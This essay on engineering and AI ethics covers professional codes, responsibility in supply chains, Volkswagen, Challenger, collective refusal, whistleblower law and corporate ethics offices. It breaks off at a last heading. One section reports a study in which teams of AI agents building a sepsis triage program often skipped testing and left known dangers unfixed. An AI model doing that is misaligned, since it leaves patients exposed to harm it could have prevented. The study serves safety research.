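In the same year as Thompson's article, the philosopher John Ladd argued against having professional codes of ethics at all in *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics*. He argued that ethics consists of reflection and argument, so an association can't settle an ethical question by voting on a document. In his view, if the association punishes members who disobey the document, it has written a set of rules and mislabeled them as ethics.

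Ladd also thought that codes do harm by drawing attention to "micro-ethical" problems, such as a professional's honesty towards a client, and away from "macro-ethical" ones that the whole profession faces. Herkert applied this distinction to engineering in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (2004). He defined microethics as concerning individuals and relations within the profession, which includes issues such as bribery, and macroethics as concerning the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology, which includes issues such as sustainable development. He found that teaching and research had concentrated on microethics. In AI, whether an engineer may falsify a test of a facial recognition system is a microethical question, but whether the police should have such a system is a macroethical one.

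The two overlap. An engineer who reports a test honestly may give the public the facts it needs to decide whether the police should have the system. The philosopher Michael Davis called the distinction "elusive" in the title of a *Journal of Applied Ethics and Philosophy* paper.

Ladd's complaint fits the earliest codes best. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) notes that in 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members to treat their client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation. The members' duty to the public was mainly to educate it. Modern engineering codes put the public's safety first, and the ACM asks its members to consider the wider effects of their work. But someone who accepts this duty may control only a small part of what produces those effects.

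### One harm through a supply chain

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, which an acquaintance made with a commercial voice-cloning service. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that the regulator also fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting the calls.

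The table shows what people at each stage of such a chain can usually decide.

| Stage | What someone there can decide | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which recordings to collect, and whether to ask the speakers for consent | Whose voices customers later clone |
| Model | How much audio the model needs to copy a voice, and whether its output carries a hidden mark | Which companies build products on the model |
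| Product | Whether to block politicians' voices, check consent and keep records of users | What a customer does with a recording after downloading it |
| Customer | What the message says and who receives it | How the service works |
| Phone company | How strictly to check who is calling | What the caller says |

The data engineer could satisfy a principle such as "respect consent" for every speaker in her dataset without protecting Biden, whose voice the customer supplied later. The model engineer could make the system more accurate for people who have lost their speech, but this would also make a fake of the president's voice more convincing. The product engineer is in the best position to prevent the harm, because she can block the voices of well-known politicians. But her manager would have to accept losing some customers, and a determined consultant might go to a competitor.

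Knowledge of risks also gets lost along the chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the final user may not know of a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, did not notice it, or built a component that is dangerous only when combined with someone else's. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

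David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often felt that the questions in the guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility, and belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this finding to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts. Engineers take responsibility for the parts they control and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study, found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and left the main responsibility to the user, even if they were otherwise conscientious.

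Some of these engineers were right that they controlled little. Others may have used the division of work as an excuse to stop asking questions. Interviews are a poor way to tell the two groups apart, because both would describe their jobs in much the same way.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether dividing up the work changes behaviour even when everyone has the power to prevent the harm. Its subjects were AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), not people, and all of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

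The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to miss the safety target or exceed the budget. In the teams, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts, one for each of the other agents.

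When the most capable model worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. For two older models the gap was only about one and five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the program, found the danger and tried to fix it. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility. The explanation worked less well on a second task, a program for recommending news articles, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

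Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Professional codes similarly give every member a personal duty to society.

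The comparison between AI agents and people is only suggestive. Developers train the agents to follow instructions closely, which may make them unusually reluctant to go beyond an assigned part. The agents also have no careers to protect. An engineer may know exactly what is wrong with the whole product and keep working because her manager told her to.

### The engineers who objected at Volkswagen

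Some of Volkswagen's engineers did speak up. In 2006 the company began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the US Department of Justice, selling these "clean diesel" cars in the United States was an important strategic goal for management. When the people in charge of the design realised the engine could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers, they decided to use software that cheated official tests.

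Volkswagen engineers objected to the emissions software in late 2006, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. A manager decided to continue and told those present, "in sum and substance, not to get caught". Others objected the following year, and the company again continued. Later, some cars broke down because they stayed in test mode on the road. Supervisors worked with engineers to fix this and encouraged them to conceal the software further. An outside engineering firm, IAV, helped design and test the software, and agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

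In Rest's terms, the engineers who objected had noticed the issue, judged it correctly and put it ahead of their managers' wishes when they spoke up, so a clearer code of ethics could have added little. The law was also clear, and Volkswagen alone agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. But the objectors lacked the authority to stop production, and the managers who had it were committed to selling the cars.

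The case has limits as evidence. The published record doesn't show how many engineers objected or whether any refused to work on the software, and other engineers willingly improved it for years. The case also involved deliberate crimes, so it is a better example of how little an objection can achieve inside a company than of harm without a wrongdoer.

### What software engineers do with their concerns

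In *It's about power*, a broader study of what happens after an engineer has an ethical concern, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They asked respondents, without supplying a list of principles, whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. Military uses came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

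How a concern was received depended on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and his employer investigated it at once because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. The same engineer later had to write a feature that rounded the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He suggested that the program flag doubtful cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

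Concerns about a whole product were even harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concerns because the only remedy would have been to close the company.

Some engineers succeeded with arguments that weren't about ethics. A researcher who worried that a facial identification system would enable surveillance persuaded his managers to build a less intrusive one by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. Another engineer quoted his organisation's code of ethics when he asked senior managers to invest more in checking the employers on a job-matching service or slow the project down. Afterwards, a director told him that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

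Refusal also had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager that he would not endanger patients by rushing out an update, and that the manager should discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered. Some people deliberately worked badly or moved to another project, but the original project continued without them. One contractor who turned down a job learned that the company had hired someone else. In other cases, the client canceled because a key developer left.

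Money was the most obvious obstacle. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to act, and one could afford to leave because he had received his father's life insurance. Immigrants on work visas risked having to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. A friendly workplace could also be an obstacle, since some people didn't want to upset a boss they liked.

The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are or how often raising them works. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time. Still, these engineers recognised problems without a checklist. Most then dealt with them alone, and only two mentioned unions as a way of pursuing ethical concerns.

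### Davis's reply: refusing as engineers

Davis defends codes because they can make an engineer less alone. He and Luegenbiehl begin with the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund then approved the launch, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

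Luegenbiehl and Davis ask why Lund should have followed his profession's code when his employer wanted otherwise. Without a code, they argue, an engineer who refuses dangerous work can object only as a private person. Her employer can treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with an engineer who doesn't share them. If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, the replacement will refuse too, and the employer gains nothing by replacing her. Every engineer benefits from this arrangement, so Lund could not fairly make an exception for himself.

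This turns the code from a list of personal duties into an agreement between colleagues, and it answers much of the complaint that codes isolate the individual. But it depends on engineers generally keeping to the agreement. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code nobody followed would be "a dead letter", and that Lund would then have had no professional reason to obey it.

The Challenger launch also shows how much authority matters. Thiokol's engineers agreed with one another, as the theory requires, but the launch still went ahead because Lund changed his mind. His position was unusually strong because NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, a veto that few software engineers have.

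Professional societies could help members support one another, but Herkert describes how the largest one retreated from doing so. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted a code in 1990 that commits members to help colleagues follow it. In 1996 its ethics committee opened a hotline, which engineers used to report falsified quality tests and design flaws that could endanger the public. The IEEE's executive committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year, and in 1998 rejected its own task force's advice to reopen it. New by-laws then prohibited the ethics committee from advising individuals.

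Opponents of the hotline cited legal liability, and some worried that the IEEE would have to mediate between members and their employers. Herkert also suspects corporate influence, because many leaders of engineering societies have moved into management and many companies pay for their employees to take part. The societies have been bolder on public questions such as sustainable development, where they can issue a joint statement without opposing a member's employer.

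### When enough people refuse

A small example shows what Davis's agreement has to achieve. Suppose ten engineers work on a harmful project, and the company will abandon it if at least four refuse to continue. If fewer refuse, each refuser loses 10, perhaps through a missed promotion. If enough refuse, everyone gains 15 when the project ends, but each refuser still loses 2 for annoying her manager. Each engineer's result therefore depends on what the other nine do.

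| Number of colleagues who refuse | Her result if she refuses | Her result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −10 | 0 |
| Exactly 3 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 15 − 2 = 13 | 15 |

An outcome is stable if nobody can do better by changing only her own choice. Having nobody refuse is stable, because the first engineer to refuse would lose 10. Having exactly four refuse is also stable. If one of the four gave in, the project would resume and she would get 0 instead of 13, while a fifth refuser would get 13 instead of 15. No other number is stable, because each refuser would do better to give in. With one, two or three refusers, the project goes ahead anyway, and with five or more, the others are enough to stop it.

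The same ten people, with the same values, could therefore end up in either situation. If four refuse, the group gains 4 × 13 + 6 × 15 = 142. If nobody refuses, it gains nothing, even though all ten would prefer the project to stop.

Whether an engineer gains by refusing depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. Suppose she thinks that either exactly three of them will refuse, with probability *p*, or none will. On average, refusing gives her 13*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 10/23, or about 43%. A code can help by raising *p*, but only if engineers have seen their colleagues follow it. A pledge to refuse that takes effect only once four people have signed would help more, because nobody would risk losing 10 by refusing alone. Some engineers might still wait for others to sign.

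The number needed matters too. If the company could quickly hire three replacements, it would take seven refusals to stop the project.

A survey gives a rough idea of how many engineers might refuse without coordination. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers from two Oslo institutions. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as one for watching citizens. If the other 26% would all refuse, a random team of ten would have between two and three refusers on average, and only about a quarter of teams would have four or more. Real refusals may be rarer, since refusing in a survey has no consequences.

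### From Project Maven to 2026

The best-known collective protest by technology workers began in 2018, when Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them, perhaps one in twenty, signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI principles, which therefore can't have caused the protest.

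Another case from that year is closer to the example of the ten engineers. Bloomberg reported that nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature called an "air gap", which the company needed to bid for sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature. Nine refusals were enough to delay it because these engineers were hard to replace.

Both victories were partial. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google later developed an air-gapped cloud service. Engineers at one company can delay a project or raise its cost, but they can't stop a customer from buying elsewhere. Widder and colleagues note that Palantir's chief executive has said some of his favourite employees left over the company's contract with the US immigration authorities, but the contract continued.

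Later protests at Google had less success. In April 2024 employees occupied offices to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days and more later, and kept the contract. Nimbus was worth far more than Google's part in Maven, and technology workers had less bargaining power after the 2023 layoffs. Either difference could explain the result.

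In 2025 Microsoft also fired employees who protested over its work for the Israeli military. But that September it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the military was using them to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed, because the workers had demanded much more and the company acted after the newspaper produced evidence.

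In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They asked their own companies to keep to the same limits. Within days, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Employees give up less by signing a letter than by refusing to work, so a letter puts less pressure on a company.

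These cases are few, and they are a biased sample because journalists are more likely to hear about a large protest than about four people who quietly declined a task. They partly support Davis, since engineers who acted together sometimes achieved what the isolated engineers in Widder and colleagues' study could not. But those who acted together organised as employees of one company, over a particular contract, and there is little sign that a professional code brought them together.

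### What whistleblower laws protect

Laws can reduce the risk an engineer takes when she acts before others do. In the example, suppose a law meant that an engineer whose refusal failed lost 2 instead of 10. She would then need only a 13% chance that three colleagues would join her, instead of 43%. But a situation in which nobody refuses would still be stable, because anyone who refused alone would lose 2.

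Most whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, which is different from refusing to take part in it. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids employers from dismissing or demoting workers for reporting breaches of certain EU laws, if the workers had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. An employer that punishes someone after a report must show that it had another reason. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Volkswagen engineers in Germany had no comparable protection in 2006, because the country did not pass a general whistleblower law until 2023.

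California's law on advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It protects employees of the companies that develop these models if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents and they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that a hiring program was unfair would not be protected.

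An older section of California's labour code bars employers from punishing workers who refuse to take part in something that would break the law. This would protect an engineer in California who refused to write software to cheat an emissions test. It would not have protected the Google employees who objected to Project Maven, because analysing drone footage for the Pentagon was legal. Engineers therefore have the least protection when they refuse work that is legal but violates an ethical principle.

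Legal protection can also come too late. An engineer may win her case after two years without a salary, and a future employer can quietly decline to hire her. If her visa depends on her job, a right to compensation may be worth little if she has to leave the country before the case is decided.

### Whether blaming structures excuses individuals

Even when incentives and the division of work cause much of the harm, an individual engineer can still be at fault. Thompson rejected the idea that only the person at the top is responsible, and also the idea that everyone in an organisation is equally responsible. He argued that officials should answer for what they personally contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excused them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* applies a similar test to companies in a supply chain, and would divide responsibility according to each one's contribution, knowledge,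 control and ability to prevent the harm. By this test, the product engineer in the voice-cloning chain is more responsible than the data engineer.

The Volkswagen case shows that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. The company's plans for the American market explain why managers wanted the software, but they did not force anyone to write it. The US Department of Justice announced that the engineer James Liang had pleaded guilty, and a court later sentenced him to 40 months in prison. US prosecutors also charged more senior employees. A company can also blame individuals to excuse itself. The Register (2016) reported that Volkswagen's executives had attributed the cheating to "a couple of software engineers", but that Liang's plea agreement traced it back about a decade to the team that designed the engines.

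Young's position is harder to defend. She thought that people who contribute to structural injustice through ordinary, lawful behaviour don't deserve blame for it, but share a responsibility to change it together. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too easily, because someone who ignores a responsibility to act year after year has eventually done something wrong.

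Nussbaum is right about engineers who could act at little risk to themselves. Young herself held that people with more power and privilege should do more, and those differences are large among software engineers. A senior developer with savings has a poor excuse for declining when three colleagues ask her to join them in refusing work. A contractor who would lose her visa has a much better one, even if both agree about the project and work under the same code of ethics.

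## How companies absorb ethics into existing routines

An engineer who objects to a project would be less alone if someone at the company had the job of pursuing her concern. By 2019 several large technology companies had hired such people. Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied these "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019).

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The researchers accepted that these people wanted to do good, but worried that companies would absorb ethics without changing their goals.

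### From public criticism to a completed form

The material from Metcalf and colleagues covers each stage of the process, though they did not follow any one criticism all the way through a company. In a hypothetical case, journalists report that the weather company sells its users' location histories, and that a man bought some to track down his former wife.

The company has to respond, so it appoints an ethics owner. Nearly all the interviewees gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. The new ethics owner then has to find a place among departments that already handle law, safety, policy, research and social responsibility. The researchers observed that "ethics" tended to mean whatever a company was not yet doing but already could. Checking who buys the data would fit that description, but giving up the sales, as the critics want, probably would not.

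She also has to persuade managers who don't report to her, and the easiest way is to describe the criticism as a risk to the company. The executives then discuss lawsuits, fines and headlines instead of the woman's safety, which the journalists had written about. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money". Google's parent company, Alphabet, similarly warned investors in its annual report for 2018 that ethical problems with AI products might reduce its revenue.

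Restating a harm to users as a risk to the company gets managers' attention, but it can change the decision. Suppose a practice earns the company 2 million a year and does harm that users would pay 5 million to prevent. If managers expect a 10% chance each year of a scandal costing the company 10 million, their expected loss is 1 million, so the practice looks worthwhile. Anyone who counted the users' losses would stop it, but these managers would do so only if they put the chance of a scandal above 20%.

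Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a case of this in software that rates suppliers for the risk of forced labour. Harm to workers received most attention when it became a legal, financial or reputational risk to the company buying from the supplier. One interviewee doubted that reducing a company's risk would do much for workers, because the company can simply avoid risky suppliers.

Once the weather company has defined a risk, it can manage that risk with a review or a checklist. A team that wants to sell data to a new buyer now fills in a form about the buyer's identity and purpose, and a reviewer signs it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that such processes may offer only "the illusion of completion", as if the company had finished dealing with ethics.

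Meanwhile, the team's targets stay the same. An ethics owner told the researchers that companies rewarded employees for revenue, launches and the time users spent on a product. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. The weather company's best salespeople therefore still earn their bonuses by selling location histories, though they now have a form to complete first.

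The form may be worth having, since it could stop a buyer like the man in the news story. But it has no place for the critics' original question of whether the company should sell the histories at all.

### Three beliefs that narrow the choices

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this narrowing to three beliefs they found throughout their interviews. The first is meritocracy, the idea that successful people owe their position to ability. It encourages companies to assume that anyone talented enough to build a product is also the best judge of its effects on society. Engineers can then dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic, and people at industry events can dismiss lawmakers who don't understand the technical details. Codes, checklists and ethics training suit this belief because they rely on engineers' own judgement. They also make it easier to blame individual engineers when something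 goes wrong.

Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical solution. A consultant told the researchers that a company would have no "issue with the AI" if it selected its data well, checked them for fairness and kept good records. That may be sound advice for a program that makes mistakes, but many of the most persistent harms come from products that work as intended, as Moss pointed out at a seminar described in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). For example, a more accurate location history would have helped the man find his former wife sooner.

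The third belief, market fundamentalism, is that the market will recognise and reward the best products. Ethics owners therefore looked for practices that would not reduce profits. One executive feared that a company following rules that "don't even exist" would fall behind its competitors. A senior researcher said that employees would ignore any process that slowed them down without adding value, because nobody could make them follow it.

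The beliefs reinforce one another, since commercial success looks like proof of talent, and talent makes a technical solution seem likely. However, 17 interviews can't show how many people in the industry hold these beliefs, or how much the beliefs themselves influence decisions. An executive who expects to lose customers by acting alone may be right about the market. In that case, changing her beliefs would achieve less than a law that bound her competitors too.

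Organisations without shareholders can face similar pressure. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed an adviser to civil society groups who said that the real customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the person it is supposed to help.

### Normal mishaps and shared blind spots

Metcalf and colleagues saw two dangers in building ethics procedures around these beliefs. One is that ethical mishaps become normal. They took this idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book on the Challenger disaster covers the years before the launch as well as the night before it.

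Hot gas had damaged the rocket seals on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided the risk was acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. They followed NASA's procedures conscientiously, but each decision became a precedent for the next, until they expected damage they had once seen as a warning. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance".

The weather company's reviewer could make the same mistake. She might approve the sale of month-old location histories, then week-old ones, then yesterday's, each time because the previous sale had caused no scandal. Metcalf and colleagues think technology companies are even more vulnerable to this mistake than NASA, which had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, such as the death of a crew. Technology companies have no agreed limits of this kind, and many admire people who break rules.

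Appointing a specialist may even make matters worse. Metcalf and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks expanded their use of risky new derivatives after hiring chief risk officers. Pernell and her colleagues suggested that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for watching the risks. A product team with an ethics owner might relax in the same way, but the interviews with ethics owners contain no direct evidence of this. The interviews also don't document a series of mishaps like the one Vaughan reconstructed from NASA's records, so the comparison with Challenger is a warning about what could happen.

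The other danger is "blinkered isomorphism". Sociologists use "isomorphism" for the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike, partly because they copy one another when unsure what to do. Technology companies copy with a restricted view because they hear about competitors' scandals but seldom about products that a competitor decided not to launch. They may then all prepare for the last scandal and miss the same everyday harms. For example, after reports that facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker skin, every company might test its system's accuracy by skin colour without asking whether shops should identify their customers.

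Companies that imitate one another also tend to copy visible gestures, such as a blog post or a new ethics initiative. One engineer admitted that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". At the Stanford seminar, Moss recommended that ethics owners write detailed case studies of what had and had not worked, and meet regularly to talk without first clearing their remarks with the press department. Some were already sharing cases semi-secretly.

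### Why a formal policy can leave the work alone

Sociologists explained much of this long before companies hired ethics owners. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies and offices because outsiders expect them, not because they improve the work. Following every policy closely could disrupt that work, so organisations keep their policies separate from what staff do each day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the example of a head teacher who introduces a policy to improve lessons but rarely visits classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

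Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) later distinguished two kinds of decoupling. If the weather company announced that it would review every buyer but its teams skipped the reviews, policy would be decoupled from practice. If the teams completed every review but users were no safer, the means would be decoupled from the ends. Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind has become more common because the public now demands more openness, and a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest. The second kind is especially likely where results are hard to measure, which is why Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate. It is also closest to absorption, because everyone can follow the procedure honestly.

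The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors often can't inspect the quality of the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into producing records auditors can check. An auditor at the weather company could confirm that every sale had a signed form without finding out whether any buyer had misused the data.

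Such records can eventually influence what counts as complying with the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman pointed out in a 1992 article that American civil rights law prohibited discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written policies. In later research, she and her colleagues found that judges had come to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

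The same could happen with AI if legislators require companies to "manage risk" without specifying what counts as a good result. Regulators may then accept whatever reviews the companies already use, and a company could use a procedure that protects nobody as its legal defence.

### Telling absorption from ethics washing

A company could also set up the weather app's review only to quiet the journalists or discourage a new law. That would be ethics washing, even if a sincere company used an identical form.

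Researchers disagree about whether ethics washing has to be intentional. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) found that some definitions refer to a company's intentions and others to its behaviour. They chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. By their definition, a company is ethics washing if it advertises a commitment to ethics but does not act sufficiently in line with it. A sincere company could therefore be ethics washing if it overstated what its reviews achieved.

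This definition suits a customer who only wants to know whether to trust the company. For someone trying to change the company, the purpose matters more. Sincere managers may improve a review if an ethics owner shows them that it doesn't work, but cynical managers already know it doesn't. Rozeboom's *Corporate Sincerity* counts a company's statement as sincere only if the values it expresses guide what the company says and does. If that is right, an investigator with access to internal records should be able to look for evidence of sincerity.

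| Evidence | More likely if the company is sincere | More likely if it is ethics washing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from when it created the review | Managers discuss harm to users | Managers discuss headlines and pending laws |
| Its response to a harm that no outsider knows about | It acts as it would after a scandal | It waits to see whether anyone finds out |
| Its response to evidence that the review changes nothing | It repairs the review or stops advertising it | It hides the evidence and keeps advertising |
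| Its public claims about the review | They match the reviewer's real powers | They describe powers the reviewer lacks |

None of these signs is conclusive, since managers in the same company can have different motives. Publishing principles is not in itself a sign of ethics washing either. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that principles are easy to use for ethics washing because they cost little and hardly affect daily work, but it attributes the problem to the failure to turn them into regular practice.

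Whether an ethics office has any effect is a separate question from whether the company is sincere. Biddle and colleagues argue that an office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if the company can't easily replace it, and if closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work. They suggest asking whether the office has ever refused to approve a project, whether the project team obeyed, how large the office's budget is, and whether former employees may criticise the company. An unpaid outside council whose advice engineers could ignore, such as the one Google announced in 2019 and dissolved after nine days, would fail this test. Biddle and colleagues argue that outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics washing if a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer such questions.

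A powerful ethics office does not necessarily protect users. A company might find its office indispensable because it keeps the company out of court. Biddle and colleagues describe a "co-opted" office, which promotes ethics in some decisions but uses its power to cover up misconduct in other cases. An office with no power might still do a little good if an engineer reads one of its posters and reconsiders a decision.

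### Authority, incentives and personal risk

Two later interview studies found that most people working on AI ethics had little power of this kind. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Several thought colleagues listened to their concerns only because they themselves were senior.

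Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money these people needed, and some teams consulted them only after training a model, when changes would delay the launch. One director said he had never needed the company's fairness team because ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

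A clear mandate can help. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed a researcher at an international organisation who could refuse to share trafficking victims' records with the police because the researcher's unit was responsible for protecting victims. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended giving people at different levels a veto over an AI system that nobody could overrule.

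Incentives were a problem in both studies. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations mostly acted on ethics after bad publicity or legal pressure, so employees asked in meetings what would happen if journalists found out. Many had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or revenue. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had to show that a harmful feature would cost the company more than fixing it, but he never saw evidence that concrete. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and he had no answer.

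Some ethics staff adapted by presenting their concerns as ways to improve products. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Engineers cooperated with her, and this probably improved some products. But it also absorbed ethics into ordinary product work, because she could not use that argument against a product that worked well and did harm. Companies also tend to avoid more political words such as "justice" in public, according to research that Wilfley and colleagues cite.

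Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder, since ethics staff depended on personal relationships. The intern had three bosses in three months. The work was also risky. One man started his company's AI ethics programme but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, without the seniority or protection to do so safely. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up and met more hostility when they did. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

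Conditions have improved since then in some respects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, a few committed individuals improvised tests for fairness. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, established testing procedures and company-wide rules. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people in the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

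A few companies have also changed some employees' performance targets to include good documentation of how their models behave, so the last stage of absorption, in which the targets stay the same, does not always occur. But these targets reward the record and not a better product, which is the problem Power described. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The count can't show whether this is becoming less common, because it combines studies from all six years. The problem appears to be worse in start-ups, which have less time and money to spare.

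The weak position of ethics staff also affects people outside these companies, so *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) treats it as a problem of AI governance as well as internal management.

### What ethics staff cannot tell an interviewer

Nearly all this evidence comes from people describing their own jobs. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work (contextual inquiry), and two ran controlled experiments. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, and all have written studies of this kind.

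Interviews are especially likely to miss successes. Suppose an ethics owner reviews 50 products in a year, stops three and improves seven. Outsiders will see the 47 products that reach the market, but they won't know about the three she stopped or which seven she improved. If one of the 47 causes a scandal, her record will look like a complete failure. A confidentiality agreement may prevent her from correcting this impression in an interview. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned such agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

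Other gaps in the evidence could make companies look better than they are. People who left the field in frustration may be harder to find, and those who stayed may be afraid to criticise their employer. Ethics owners may also overestimate their influence. A product manager who agrees to delay a launch for an ethics review might have delayed it anyway because the software wasn't ready.

Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. This figure could mean that clients ignore most recommendations, or that most auditors have had at least one ignored over several years.

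Companies could produce much better evidence. They could record each team's plans before an ethics review and compare them with what the team released. They could also randomly assign projects to a review either at the design stage or just before launch, then compare the resulting products. An independent researcher could publish the totals without naming cancelled products.

### Whether routines can give ethics force

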